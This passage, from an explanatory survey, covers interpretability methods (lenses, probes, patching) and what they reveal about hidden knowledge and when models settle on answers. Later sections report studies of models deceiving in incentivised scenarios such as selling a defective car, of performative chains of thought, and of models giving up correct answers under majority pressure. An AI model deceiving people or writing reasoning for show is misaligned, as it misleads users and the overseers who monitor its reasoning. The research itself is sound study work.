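Lens swaps are probably less vulnerable than a trained search, because no one optimises a lens vector to produce a particular answer. Researchers could check this with Liu and Chen's test, by holding later neurons within their normal range during a swap from "spider" to "ant". If the answer still changed to 6, the swap would be better evidence of how the model normally finds the answer.

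### When later layers compensate

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* removed the lens direction for a concept that the model needed to answer a prompt. In the looped model Ouro, 71% of answers stayed the same. Removing the direction only during the second pass changed no answers, which could be misread as evidence that the second pass doesn't carry the concept.

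However, the later passes had reconstructed the removed information. When the researchers removed ten directions instead of one, ablating the second pass did affect the answers. Removing the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer, so the main ablation's effects were specific to the concept. Liu and Chen mention that a similar problem, called self-repair, complicates any method that measures effects on later layers. Ablating one direction therefore tends to understate how much a model depends on the information.

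### Where an intervention works and where the model decides

Researchers often patch one layer at a time and look for the layer where the output changes most. In the two-bit model, replacing the whole hidden state at layer $l$ with one from another text has no effect, because the attention head copies $c$ into the state afterwards. Replacing it after the head has run changes the output completely. Comparing the two patches shows when $c$ reaches the last position, but $c$ was already present at the earlier word. Since the final hidden state determines the output, patching the last layer always produces the other text's output, even if the model computed its original answer much earlier.

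Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* that replacing the full state at one late layer usually changed a model's behaviour. Replacing only what that layer's attention or feed-forward network added changed it much less often. They therefore describe the layer as a point of leverage rather than the place where the model computes its decision.

An intervention is more informative about when the model uses a value if it fails at later layers as well as earlier ones. In the arithmetic example on Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues changed one intermediate result at a time by adding the average difference between states with the old value and states with the new one. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71 on their scale from 0 to 100, and changing 42 did so around layer 79. Changing 49, the final result, worked only in the last few layers. Earlier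 changes probably failed because the model had not yet computed the value and would write it later regardless, and later changes probably failed because the model had already used it. These depths match the order in which the numbers reached the top of the Jacobian lens's readouts, which is good evidence that the lens shows the steps when the model uses them. The experiment doesn't identify which attention heads and feed-forward networks do the arithmetic.

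## Correct answers present inside the model and missing from its output

A decoder sometimes finds the correct answer in a model's hidden states when the model outputs a wrong one. Whether this means the model knew the answer depends on how much of the computation the decoder did and whether the model could have used the information the decoder found.

### Middle layers that are more accurate than the output

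In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models prompts with up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The researchers labeled every example correctly in some prompts and swapped the labels by a fixed rule in others, marking every positive review as negative and every negative one as positive. As the number of mislabeled examples grew, the models increasingly gave the swapped label instead of making random mistakes.

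The researchers then applied the logit lens to every layer of 11 models on 14 datasets. To offset a model's general preference for one label, they counted a prediction in a two-way task as correct if the right label's probability was above its median over the dataset. Accuracy changed similarly across layers with true and false labels up to a "critical layer". In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, this came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After it, accuracy tended to keep rising with true labels but fall with false ones. With false labels, GPT-J's readout after 16 layers was more accurate than its final output on all but one dataset.

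Late attention heads seem to be responsible for the accuracy lost to false labels. Zeroing everything that GPT-J adds to the residual stream after layer 16 raised its average accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Zeroing only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6%, while zeroing only the feed-forward networks raised it to just 38.0%. With true labels, none of these changes moved accuracy by more than two points. Halawi and colleagues also identified "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed the accuracy gap between true and false labels by 38.9% on average.

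The evidence is weaker for some other models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, accuracy was 45.2% without intervention, 44.4% with the late heads zeroed, and 46.1% with the late layers zeroed entirely. Both differences from the baseline are smaller than the standard errors of about 1.5 points.

For GPT-J, this is good evidence that a better answer was available inside the model. The logit lens has no trained parameters, so it can't have learned the task, and removing the heads changed the model's output. But a gain of 10.3 points only shows that the middle layer was right and the output wrong on at least about 10% of prompts, or a sixth of those the model got wrong. The readout after layer 16 was also wrong more than half the time.

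The late heads also add information that the middle state did not yet reflect, as in the second cat and dog model. The middle readout is therefore closer to the answer the model would give without the false labels than to an answer that takes them into account. Whether the output is a mistake is also debatable, since a reader who had seen 40 consistently swapped labels might well conclude that the swapped label is the expected answer.

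The logit lens works badly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on these families with the tuned lens. They tested BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models on SICK, a test of how two sentences relate in meaning. With false labels, accuracy peaked at about 40–45% at an early layer and fell to chance at the output.

On these prompts, the tuned lens's early readout wrongly predicts that the model will give the right label, presumably because the ordinary text used to train the lens rarely contains long runs of false labels. We can't tell from the readouts alone whether the lens relied on a cue that the model itself ignores, like the bit $b$ in the two-bit model. The ablations address that doubt only for GPT-J.

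A similar pattern appears in models that process images. Fedzechkina and colleagues added noise to pictures and found that models denied the presence of an object that was there more often as the noise increased. Even under heavy noise, tuned lens readouts from the middle layers often still gave "yes" a fairly high probability. The middle layers may have detected the object, but the readouts would look the same if those layers made "yes" likely for any picture. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with pictures that don't contain the object.

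### A correct value in the final hidden state

In the GPT-J experiment, the better answer came from a middle layer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) instead looked for correct answers in the final hidden state, which the model itself decodes to produce its output. Their prompts assign a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, and later ask for the value of the first. Filler text follows each assignment and repeats "banana" 12 times to mislead the model. With about 50 possible values, guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

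Qwen2.5-3B answered 99.9% of these questions correctly with 128 tokens of filler after each assignment. Its accuracy in the probing experiment, with 256 tokens of filler, was 20%. The researchers call such failures procedural hallucinations because the prompt contains the answer but the model fails to report it.

In about 64% of its errors, the model named another of the possible values. On these trials, a linear probe of the final hidden state recovered the correct value 74% of the time, the highest accuracy of the four settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 39%. On a second task, where the model must give the first of several values assigned to the same key, the probe's accuracy was 35% and 12% at the same two filler lengths, respectively.

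The researchers trained the probe on half of the 800 prompts in each setting and tested it on the other half. They report no control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed and no test with shuffled labels. But in the setting that produced the 74% result, the same kind of probe scored only 2% on the input embeddings and 8% at layer 18. The probe therefore can't solve the task from just any state, so the final state must contain information about the correct value.

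Karim and colleagues describe this information as encoded but not used. The probe result also fits a different account, in which the model uses the information but gives it too little weight. Suppose the final state contributes 4 to the logit of "apple" because the prompt assigned it to the first key, and 6 to the logit of "banana" because it occurred so often. The model answers "banana", but a probe trained on correct answers can learn to ignore the contribution from repetition and pick "apple". The model still uses the assignment, which raises the probability of "apple" from 0.2% to 12% if only these two words count.

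The logits are consistent with this account. In a similar run with 256 tokens of filler, the correct value's logit was on average 1.8 below that of the best alternative, or odds of about 6 to 1 in the alternative's favor. It would help to know how often the correct value came second in the model's own ranking. If it did on most error trials, the probe would mainly be discounting the repeated word.

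Karim and colleagues also tried two interventions. In the first, they took activations from runs with harmless filler, in which the model answers correctly, and inserted them into the failing runs to measure how much of the correct value's lead over its competitor this restored. Inserting the attention output of the best single layer restored 18% to 36% of the lost lead, depending on the model, while inserting some late feed-forward outputs reduced the lead further. In the second, they repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler.

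Both interventions bring in information from elsewhere, so neither isolates what the probe found in the failing runs. The first shows which components differ between a successful run and a failing one, and the second puts another copy of the answer near the question. A direct test would be to remove the probe's direction for the correct value in failing runs and check whether that value's logit falls. Strengthening the same direction would show whether a stronger version of the signal already present could have led the model to answer correctly.

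### What the final scores still contain

Information that is missing from the answer may still be present in the output scores. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared what linear probes could recover at different stages when a model answered "yes" or "no" to a question about a picture. One property they probed for was which of eight colors the object in the question had. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were as follows.

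| Input to the probe | Accuracy for color |
|---|---|
| Best single hidden state | 85% |
| Tuned lens scores for the top two answer tokens, all layers | 62% |
| Final logits for the top two answer tokens | 14% |
| As many final logits as there are tuned lens scores | 85% |
| Guessing | 12% |

The final logits of the two answers contain almost no information about color, but a few dozen other final logits contain as much as the best hidden state. Some questions named the object's color, which made it easier to recover. Probes recovered properties that the question didn't mention less accurately, but still well above chance. When the researchers kept only the 20 highest logits, as many commercial interfaces do, color accuracy was still 37% to 48%.

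The tuned lens scores kept more information about the properties of other objects in the picture than the final logits did. When the probe estimated the number of other objects, its average error was 1.13 with the tuned lens scores and 1.27 with an equal number of final logits. The error was 0.60 with the best hidden state and 2.00 for the baseline.

The researchers kept all versions of a picture in the same part of the data, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing a picture from its training set. They did not intervene on the models. Properties such as the color of a background object shouldn't affect the answer, so finding them inside the model doesn't show that it failed to use something it needed.

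### Decodable and "used" information

Dai and colleagues turn the difference between what a probe can recover and what the model's own output matrix expresses into two scores. They study membership, meaning whether a text was part of a model's training data. For each token of a reference text, they compute three losses, each the negative log-probability of that token. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}$ comes from a constant guess based on token frequencies, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ from a linear probe of the hidden state at layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}$ from the logit lens at that layer. The scores are

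$$D(l) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}\big], \qquad U(l) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}\big]$$

They call $D$ decodable information and $U$ used information. If the constant guess gives a token 1% probability, the probe 20% and the lens 5%, the token contributes $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, to $D$ and $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, to $U$. The 1.4-nat difference is information that the probe can recover but the output matrix does not express. The researchers test each probe on questions it was not trained on.

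To isolate the effect of membership, they measure how much further training changes each score, then subtract the change for texts outside the training set (non-members) from the change for texts inside it (members). Ordinary fine-tuning of Tulu2-7B on mathematics problems increased both scores more for members than for non-members. Two methods that use reinforcement learning to make a model reproduce its training texts barely changed $D$ but lowered $U$ by as much as 0.83 nats. With one of these methods, the fall at the final layer was 0.18 to 0.20 nats smaller for members. This training thus mainly changed how strongly the output matrix expresses the reference text, and had much less effect on what a probe could find.

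At the final layer, $U$ describes the model's actual output, but calling it "used information" still overstates what it measures. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2-7B with rewards for correct final answers. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 54.9% to 71.8%, while $U$ at the final layer fell by 0.53 nats. The model solved more problems while assigning lower probability to the exact wording of the reference solutions, so a fall in $U$ doesn't show that the model has stopped using something it knows. Karim and colleagues' measure of used information has a different weakness. It depends only on which value the model chooses, so in the example with "apple" and "banana" it would miss the effect of the assignment on the probabilities.

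Dai and colleagues also swapped hidden states between the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning. On one dataset, the membership effect appeared between layers 8 and 20. On the other, it appeared after layer 8, but the result for layer 20 was inconclusive. These interventions show where the effect of the training arises. But they replace the entire residual stream at the chosen positions, so they don't test whether the model could have used the particular information the probe decodes.

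### Agents that give in to a majority

A model may also give up a correct answer because others disagree with it. *Silent Dissent* (October 2026) tests whether the reasoning behind the original answer remains readable inside the model. In one example, a model has to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. It first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted participants all say "Rome". To reach Madrid, it has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to look for such intermediate steps at the position where the second answer begins.

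They tested four open models, each only on facts it had shown it knew, and fixed the layers and hypotheses before collecting the test data. Their score is how often the intermediate step appears among the top 100 tokens, minus the same figure for an unrelated control. The table shows results for the questions on which the model gave in. With the first answer visible, only Qwen3.6-27B gave in on any questions about capitals, and only 14 times. Most of the results therefore come from other kinds of question, such as naming the country where a person was born, with the city of birth as the intermediate step.

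| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | below 0.01 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that the model can compute the intermediate step, "Spain", from the question alone. The model's first answer, "Madrid", normally remains in the conversation, and the model could infer "Spain" from it. But the step was still readable when the researchers replaced that answer with a note that the model had submitted one. Hiding the answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%.

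The Jacobian lens's advantage depends partly on the top-100 cutoff. When the researchers compared full rankings instead, the logit lens also placed the original intermediate step above the control. It did about as well as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma.

To test whether the models could still use the intermediate step, the researchers added the step's Jacobian lens direction to the hidden state. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely next token in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for the direction of an unrelated control. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, with margins of error that just meet. Adding the step's direction had no more effect than the control in Gemma and no effect in Llama, although adding the answer's own direction worked in all four models. The researchers chose the strength after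 seeing the results and consider this test exploratory. It shows that the Qwen models can still get from the intermediate step to their original answer when the step is strong enough, but it doesn't show that the amount already present affected their answers.

The paper doesn't claim that the models still believed their first answer. One reason for caution is that the intermediate step associated with the majority's answer was also readable, scoring 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.16 to 0.21 in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma. Anyone who treats the original intermediate step as the model's private opinion would have to explain why the majority's step isn't one too.

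The method also misses some cases of insincerity. When a coordinator ordered the models to give a certain answer regardless of their own, the original intermediate step scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models. A model that is merely following instructions may not work out its own answer, so a low score doesn't show that the model was persuaded.

When copies of each model debated freely, majority votes based on the lens readouts were not reliably more accurate than votes based on the stated answers. In the first round, the stated answers did at least as well in every model, for instance 76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B. This remained true in later rounds for three of the models. In Qwen3.6-27B, however, the accuracy of the stated answers fell to 30% and 44%, while that of the lens readouts stayed at 66–69%. The researchers could not explain the drop, but conformity was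 not the cause. Of the 648 copies that had been right in the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no other copy had given, and only 2 adopted another copy's answer.

### Recognising answers that the model never gives

In the experiments described so far, the model could give the right answer under easier conditions. The claim that a model has hidden factual knowledge is stronger, because it includes answers the model may never produce. Fedzechkina and colleagues mention that Orgad and colleagues had earlier recovered correct answers from hidden states when the output was wrong. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies only hinted at hidden knowledge, and offers a definition of it.

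They start with a scoring method $S$ that rates a proposed answer $a$ to a question $q$. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible but wrong answer $\tilde a$. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to $S$, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

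With two correct answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three wrong ones, there are six pairs. If $S$ orders five of them correctly, $K_q$ is 0.83. A model has hidden knowledge if some scoring method that uses its internal states does better than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model judge which were correct. Their internal method was a linear classifier that used the model's hidden representation of a question and a proposed answer to predict whether the answer was correct. They compared it with three external methods: the probability the model gives the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when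 asked whether the answer is correct. In all three models, they found more knowledge with the classifier than with any external method. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list, and on 9% of the questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer.

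The classifier receives the proposed answer and only has to judge it, which is different from finding an answer in a hidden state. The "True" method also receives the proposed answer, so that alone doesn't explain the gap. The classifier had also learned from about 2,000 other questions with labelled answers, while the external methods had no training. The definition covers every external method, but the experiment tested only three. A classifier trained on the model's output scores would count as external too, and it might close part of the gap, given how much Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered from a few dozen final logits.

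Gekhman and colleagues tested the classifier's practical value by using it to select the best of the sampled answers, which improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answer. They estimate that accuracy could improve by a further 40% if the model produced the correct answers that the classifier would rank first but the model never generates. Selecting among finished answers doesn't change the model's computation, so the improvement can't show that the model could have used this knowledge itself.

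Detecting that an answer is wrong is easier than finding the right one. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using features from the two lenses such as the entropy at each layer and the rank of the token the model eventually chose. On trivia questions, the classifier was 78% accurate for Llama 2 13B with logit lens features, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common outcome and 60% for asking the model how confident it was. For Llama 3 8B, however, asking the model worked as well as the logit lens, at 79% against 78%. The tuned lens gave similar results to the logit lens for the Llama models. With either lens, the classifier's prediction gives no information about what the correct answer is.

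### Did the model know?

The evidence that a model "knows" an answer missing from its output is strongest when it doesn't depend on a trained decoder. GPT-J's middle layers, decoded with the model's own output matrix, gave better answers than its final output, and removing late attention heads brought part of that improvement to the output. The Qwen models had given the right answer before the others disagreed, and strengthening the intermediate step restored that answer in some cases. Qwen2.5-3B could report the value of a key almost perfectly when the filler was short. In each case the model has the ability that "know" implies, but something about the prompt prevents that ability from showing in the output.

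Training may also lead models to represent truth in a form that a simple decoder can read. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, shows how this can happen in a one-layer toy model. If true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements in the training text, a model can predict later tokens better by tracking whether a text is true. A probe that separates true from false statements may then be reading a distinction that the model itself developed.

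One objection is that a probe is trained on correct answers, which the model did not have. When a state contains evidence for several answers, the training labels determine which evidence the probe relies on, and the model may have gone wrong at exactly this step. The probe that finds "apple" shows that the model kept track of the assignment, but it may be only the probe that gives the assignment more weight than repetition. The objection doesn't apply to the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, neither of which is trained on correct answers. With those lenses, though, the researcher picks the correct concept out of a readout that may also contain competing ones.

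Hidden factual knowledge is the hardest case. People often recognise a name they can't recall, and we would normally say that they know it in some sense. The 9% of questions in *Inside-Out* resemble this, except that the classifier recognises the answer, not the model. The closest the model comes to recognising an answer is judging whether a proposed one is true, and it did this less accurately than the classifier.

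## When a model settles on an answer while it writes

Prediction depth is the layer at which a prediction settles, but researchers can also look for the written token after which a model's answer is settled. This matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before answering. If the answer settles early, the rest of the chain can't explain how the model arrived at it.

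### Scoring the answers the model could give

Zhang and colleagues base their commitment time on the log-odds of "yes" against "no". For each answer they list one or more wordings, such as "Verdict: yes", and calculate the probability that the model would write each wording next. The score is then

$$\delta_t = \log \sum_{y \in \text{Yes}} p(y \mid \text{text up to } t) - \log \sum_{y \in \text{No}} p(y \mid \text{text up to } t)$$

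where the probability of a wording is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model would continue with "Verdict: yes" with probability 0.02 and with "Verdict: no" with probability 0.002, the score is $\ln 10$, or 2.3. Both probabilities are small because the model would normally write something else first. The score therefore describes the answer the model would give if it skipped the rest of its reasoning, much as the logit lens skips the remaining layers.

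Zhang and colleagues define the "lead" as the number of tokens between the commitment time, again with a margin of 2, and the first point at which a simple program can find the answer in the text. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on short arithmetic questions with a fixed five-line template that ends in a verdict. Three versions ask whether the sum of four numbers is even, and one asks which of two sums is larger. The table gives averages in tokens.

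| Task | Answer visible at token | Lead | Lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 54 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 37 | 31 | 13.7 |

In the rerun, which controlled the output format more tightly, the leads were still positive but much smaller, so their size in tokens depends on the template.

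Part of the lead arises because the program counts the answer as visible only at the last line of the template. In the standard even-or-odd template, the model writes the total, then "parity = even", then "Verdict: yes", so a human reader would know the answer one line earlier. The median lead in this task was 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the end of the total to the verdict. In a typical case, the model may therefore settle on its answer when it has written the total, which determines the answer.

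The comparison task is better evidence of early commitment, because the model usually settled on an answer within the first few tokens, before it had written either sum. It got 10 of the 64 questions wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it.

### Easy to read, hard to steer

Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the score from the hidden state at layer 21. When they trained and tested it on the same kind of even-or-odd prompt, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the score. The correlation fell to 0.44 when they tested it on the reworded prompt after training it on the other two kinds. A probe trained on all three kinds worked well on each. The hidden state therefore contains the information for every kind of prompt, but a direction that works for one may work badly for another.

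Moving the hidden state along such a direction at layer 24 shifted the score the intended way in 68% of cases. The average shift was only 0.12, while the score was typically about 2.6 from zero. The preferred answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and no final answers changed in a small test of generated text. The score is therefore slightly sensitive to the direction, but this doesn't mean the model doesn't use the information, since the direction that best predicts a score need not be the one that later layers use most.

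Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found a related instability in the same Qwen model. He studied a different kind of commitment: how an answer already in the conversation influences the next one. Writing "Yes" instead of "No" as the model's first answer shifted its hidden state along a direction that was similar across topics, but changing only the system prompt reversed how the attention heads responded to it.

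### A lens at every reasoning step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens at the end of each reasoning step, in nine models and on seven benchmarks. They count a model as committed when the lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3, and compare this with whether the correct answer has appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model has settled on a wrong one.

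Li and colleagues checked the logit lens against Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model put its content into words. The two methods agreed on about 75% of steps. In nearly all other cases, only Patchscopes found the answer, so the researchers consider the logit lens cautious. A tuned lens trained on 30 examples agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four tests. However, both lenses use the same output matrix and may fail together, which weakens this support.

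Li and colleagues classify 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the model supposedly has its answer and merely continues writing. They count any mismatch during which the lens probability changes by less than 0.02. This also includes steps where the text has already stated the answer but the lens probability stays low. In 314 responses that they examined more closely, the probability averaged 0.85 during confabulated steps, as their interpretation requires. But they estimate that 85% of all confabulated steps come from responses where the lens was not at least two steps ahead of the text, so the 58% may include many steps that don't follow an early commitment.

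They also cut the reasoning off at a confabulated step and asked for an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut at a nearby one. However, they chose the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest lens probability, so one would expect the model to do well there. Another test partly avoids this problem by keeping the rest of the reasoning. Replacing the text of a confabulated step with unrelated text barely changed accuracy (−0.2 points), while replacing a nearby step's text lowered it by 2.0 points.

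To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues subtracted $\alpha$ times the hidden state's component along the answer token's output direction and let the model answer again. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong reached 55% (11 of 20) for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA, a test of planning routes through a graph. It was at most 10% on difficult science questions. The 55% comes from whichever of four layers had the largest effect, and for each layer they report only the strength $\alpha$ that had the largest effect. A strength of 1 removes the component, but a strength of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large, and some of the resulting outputs were repeated fragments of the answer. Removing a token's output direction in a late layer also makes that token hard to write, whatever answer the model has settled on. Removing a random direction at the same strength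 would show how much of the effect is general damage.

### The final answer or the next word?

A lens may show an answer because the model is about to write it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model derives 16 as a lower bound and then states that the minimum is 16. The lens probability of the answer was 0 at the derivation and 1 at the statement.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separate the two possibilities with puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in texts where it had not yet named the right one. They applied two probes to the same hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B. One identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time, while the other identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.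 One token before the conclusion named the final answer, the probe identified it 85.7% of the time, but sixteen tokens earlier its accuracy was still at chance level.

Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that could draw on all the preceding text. The final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed, so it's unclear which caused the reversal. A lens reading is at least more informative when the answer is far from being the next word.

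### Performative reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They used three methods to predict the final answer from the beginning of a chain of thought. The first was a probe that uses attention to combine the hidden states of all the tokens so far. The second was interrupting the model and making it answer. The third was having another language model read the text and report whether it pointed to an answer. When the first two methods predict the final answer much better than the reader does, this suggests that the reasoning is performative.

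On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues found that the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the models mostly recall answers to the easier questions and need the written reasoning for the harder ones.

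Probes that read only one token's hidden state performed near chance. The probe that worked had learned to predict the final answer, so like the tuned lens it gives a forecast, which can be accurate before the model has settled on an answer. Interrupting the model and forcing it to answer gets the answer from the model itself, but the interruption may prompt it to work out an answer it didn't yet have. Neither method shows that the rest of the text had no effect on the final answer.

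DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in the others. This suggests that such steps often reflect real uncertainty. Within a response, though, they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

In other models, the answer depends on the later reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measured the probability of a model's final answer given the first 10% of its reasoning, the first 20%, and so on. In nearly all the models tested, the probability kept rising as more reasoning was included.

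### Resampling the rest of the text

Another approach is to let the model continue many times from the same point and count how the attempts end. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, use this to find where reasoning turns towards deception. They built five situations in which deceiving pays, such as selling a car with hidden defects or bluffing at cards, without ever telling the model to deceive. For a text cut off after sentence $k$, they sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share $\hat p(k)$ that ended in deception. A sentence marks a commitment to deceive if

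$$\hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1) > 0.3$$

With 50 samples at each point, a difference of 0.3 is at least three standard errors, so it would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison.

In the four models tested, 16% to 58% of deceptive texts contained such a jump. On average, the first jump came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. The other texts may have become deceptive gradually, or the prompt may have made deception likely from the start. A jump also doesn't have to settle the outcome, since a rise from 10% to 45% counts even though most continuations would still be honest.

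The jumps helped locate attention heads that affect the decision. Replacing the outputs of selected heads with those from an honest continuation lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 46% to 75%. Steering one model through the same heads for 50 tokens reduced its rate of deception from 63% to 52%. However, the labels record actions, not intentions. In a maze game, for example, any advice that isn't on a shortest route counts as deceptive, even if it is a mistake.

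Models settle sooner on whether to comply with a request or refuse it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) resampled continuations of prompts that test this choice and measured variation as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of continuations with one of the two outcomes. After 20% of the thinking budget, the average was already below 0.2. For a single prompt, a value of 0.2 means that about 95% of continuations end the same way.

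### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition of commitment | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | whether the eventual answer leads from this token on | the wordings scored and the rest of this particular text |
| Lens readout | whether a decoder finds the answer in the hidden state | the decoder and the token it looks for |
| Resampled outcome | how often the model would end with this answer from here | the sampling settings and the number of continuations |

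The clearest disagreement comes from Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. At 90 points where a small reasoning model would have answered a mathematics problem correctly, they inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and giving a different one. The model was right 32.2% of the time when they made it answer immediately. When they let it continue writing, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

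Under the resampling definition, the model was still committed to the right answer after the hint. The stable-preference definition would put the usual commitment time later, after the recovery, because the preference had switched in between. Given what Han and colleagues found, a lens might well have shown the false answer when the hint named it.

The stable-preference definition can also place commitment earlier than resampling does. Suppose a model favours "yes" by a score of 2.5 after ten tokens, but in 40% of continuations it later corrects a mistake and changes to "no". In a text without that correction, the definition would place commitment at token 10 or earlier. Resampling from token 10 would show that the answer could still change.

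Forced answers can also differ from final ones in a consistent direction. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all" or the literal "at least one". In 75.3% of Phi-4-reasoning's texts, an answer forced at an early point took it to mean "some but not all", while the final answer took it to mean "at least one".

The resampled rate passes the bookmaker test that the logit lens fails. The true rate at any point is an average over everything the model might write next, so its expected change is zero. Zhou and colleagues point out that a steady rate is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is useless. If a model will always correct an error later, the rate of correct endings is 100% both before and after the correction.

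### Why commitment time can't be read off live

The stable-preference definition depends on which answer the model eventually gives and on its preference never switching again, both of which are facts about the future. In the example with the 2.5 score, texts that end in "yes" and texts that end in "no" can share the same first ten tokens, so a monitor with access only to those tokens cannot determine whether the model has committed. If the model always picks the most probable token, those tokens determine the rest of the text, but finding out what it is still requires generating it.

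Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule for use while the model writes. It stops and picks an answer once the score exceeds 2 in either direction and the last three scores favour the same answer. On the even-or-odd tasks it stopped almost immediately and picked the eventual answer only 51–52% of the time, which is about chance. In the standard version of the even-or-odd task, the preferred answer changed about four times on average before the verdict. On the comparison task, where the preference seldom changed, the rule was right 95% of the time. Rules tuned to each template were right 90–100% of the time on new examples, but they waited until a set proportion of the text had been written, which requires knowing roughly how long the text will be.

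On longer reasoning, *VERS* (2026) treated an answer as settled when four forced answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. Returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model continue. Stopping the reasoning at the same point but letting the model write its answer normally lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. The "current answer" therefore depends on how it is elicited, and an answer that looks settled may still be wrong, and the model may correct it if it keeps reasoning.

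Other live rules do better. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that answers often become stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe's confidence reached 95%, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Such a rule works if its forecasts are usually right, whereas a commitment time is a claim about when the model settled on its answer in one particular text.

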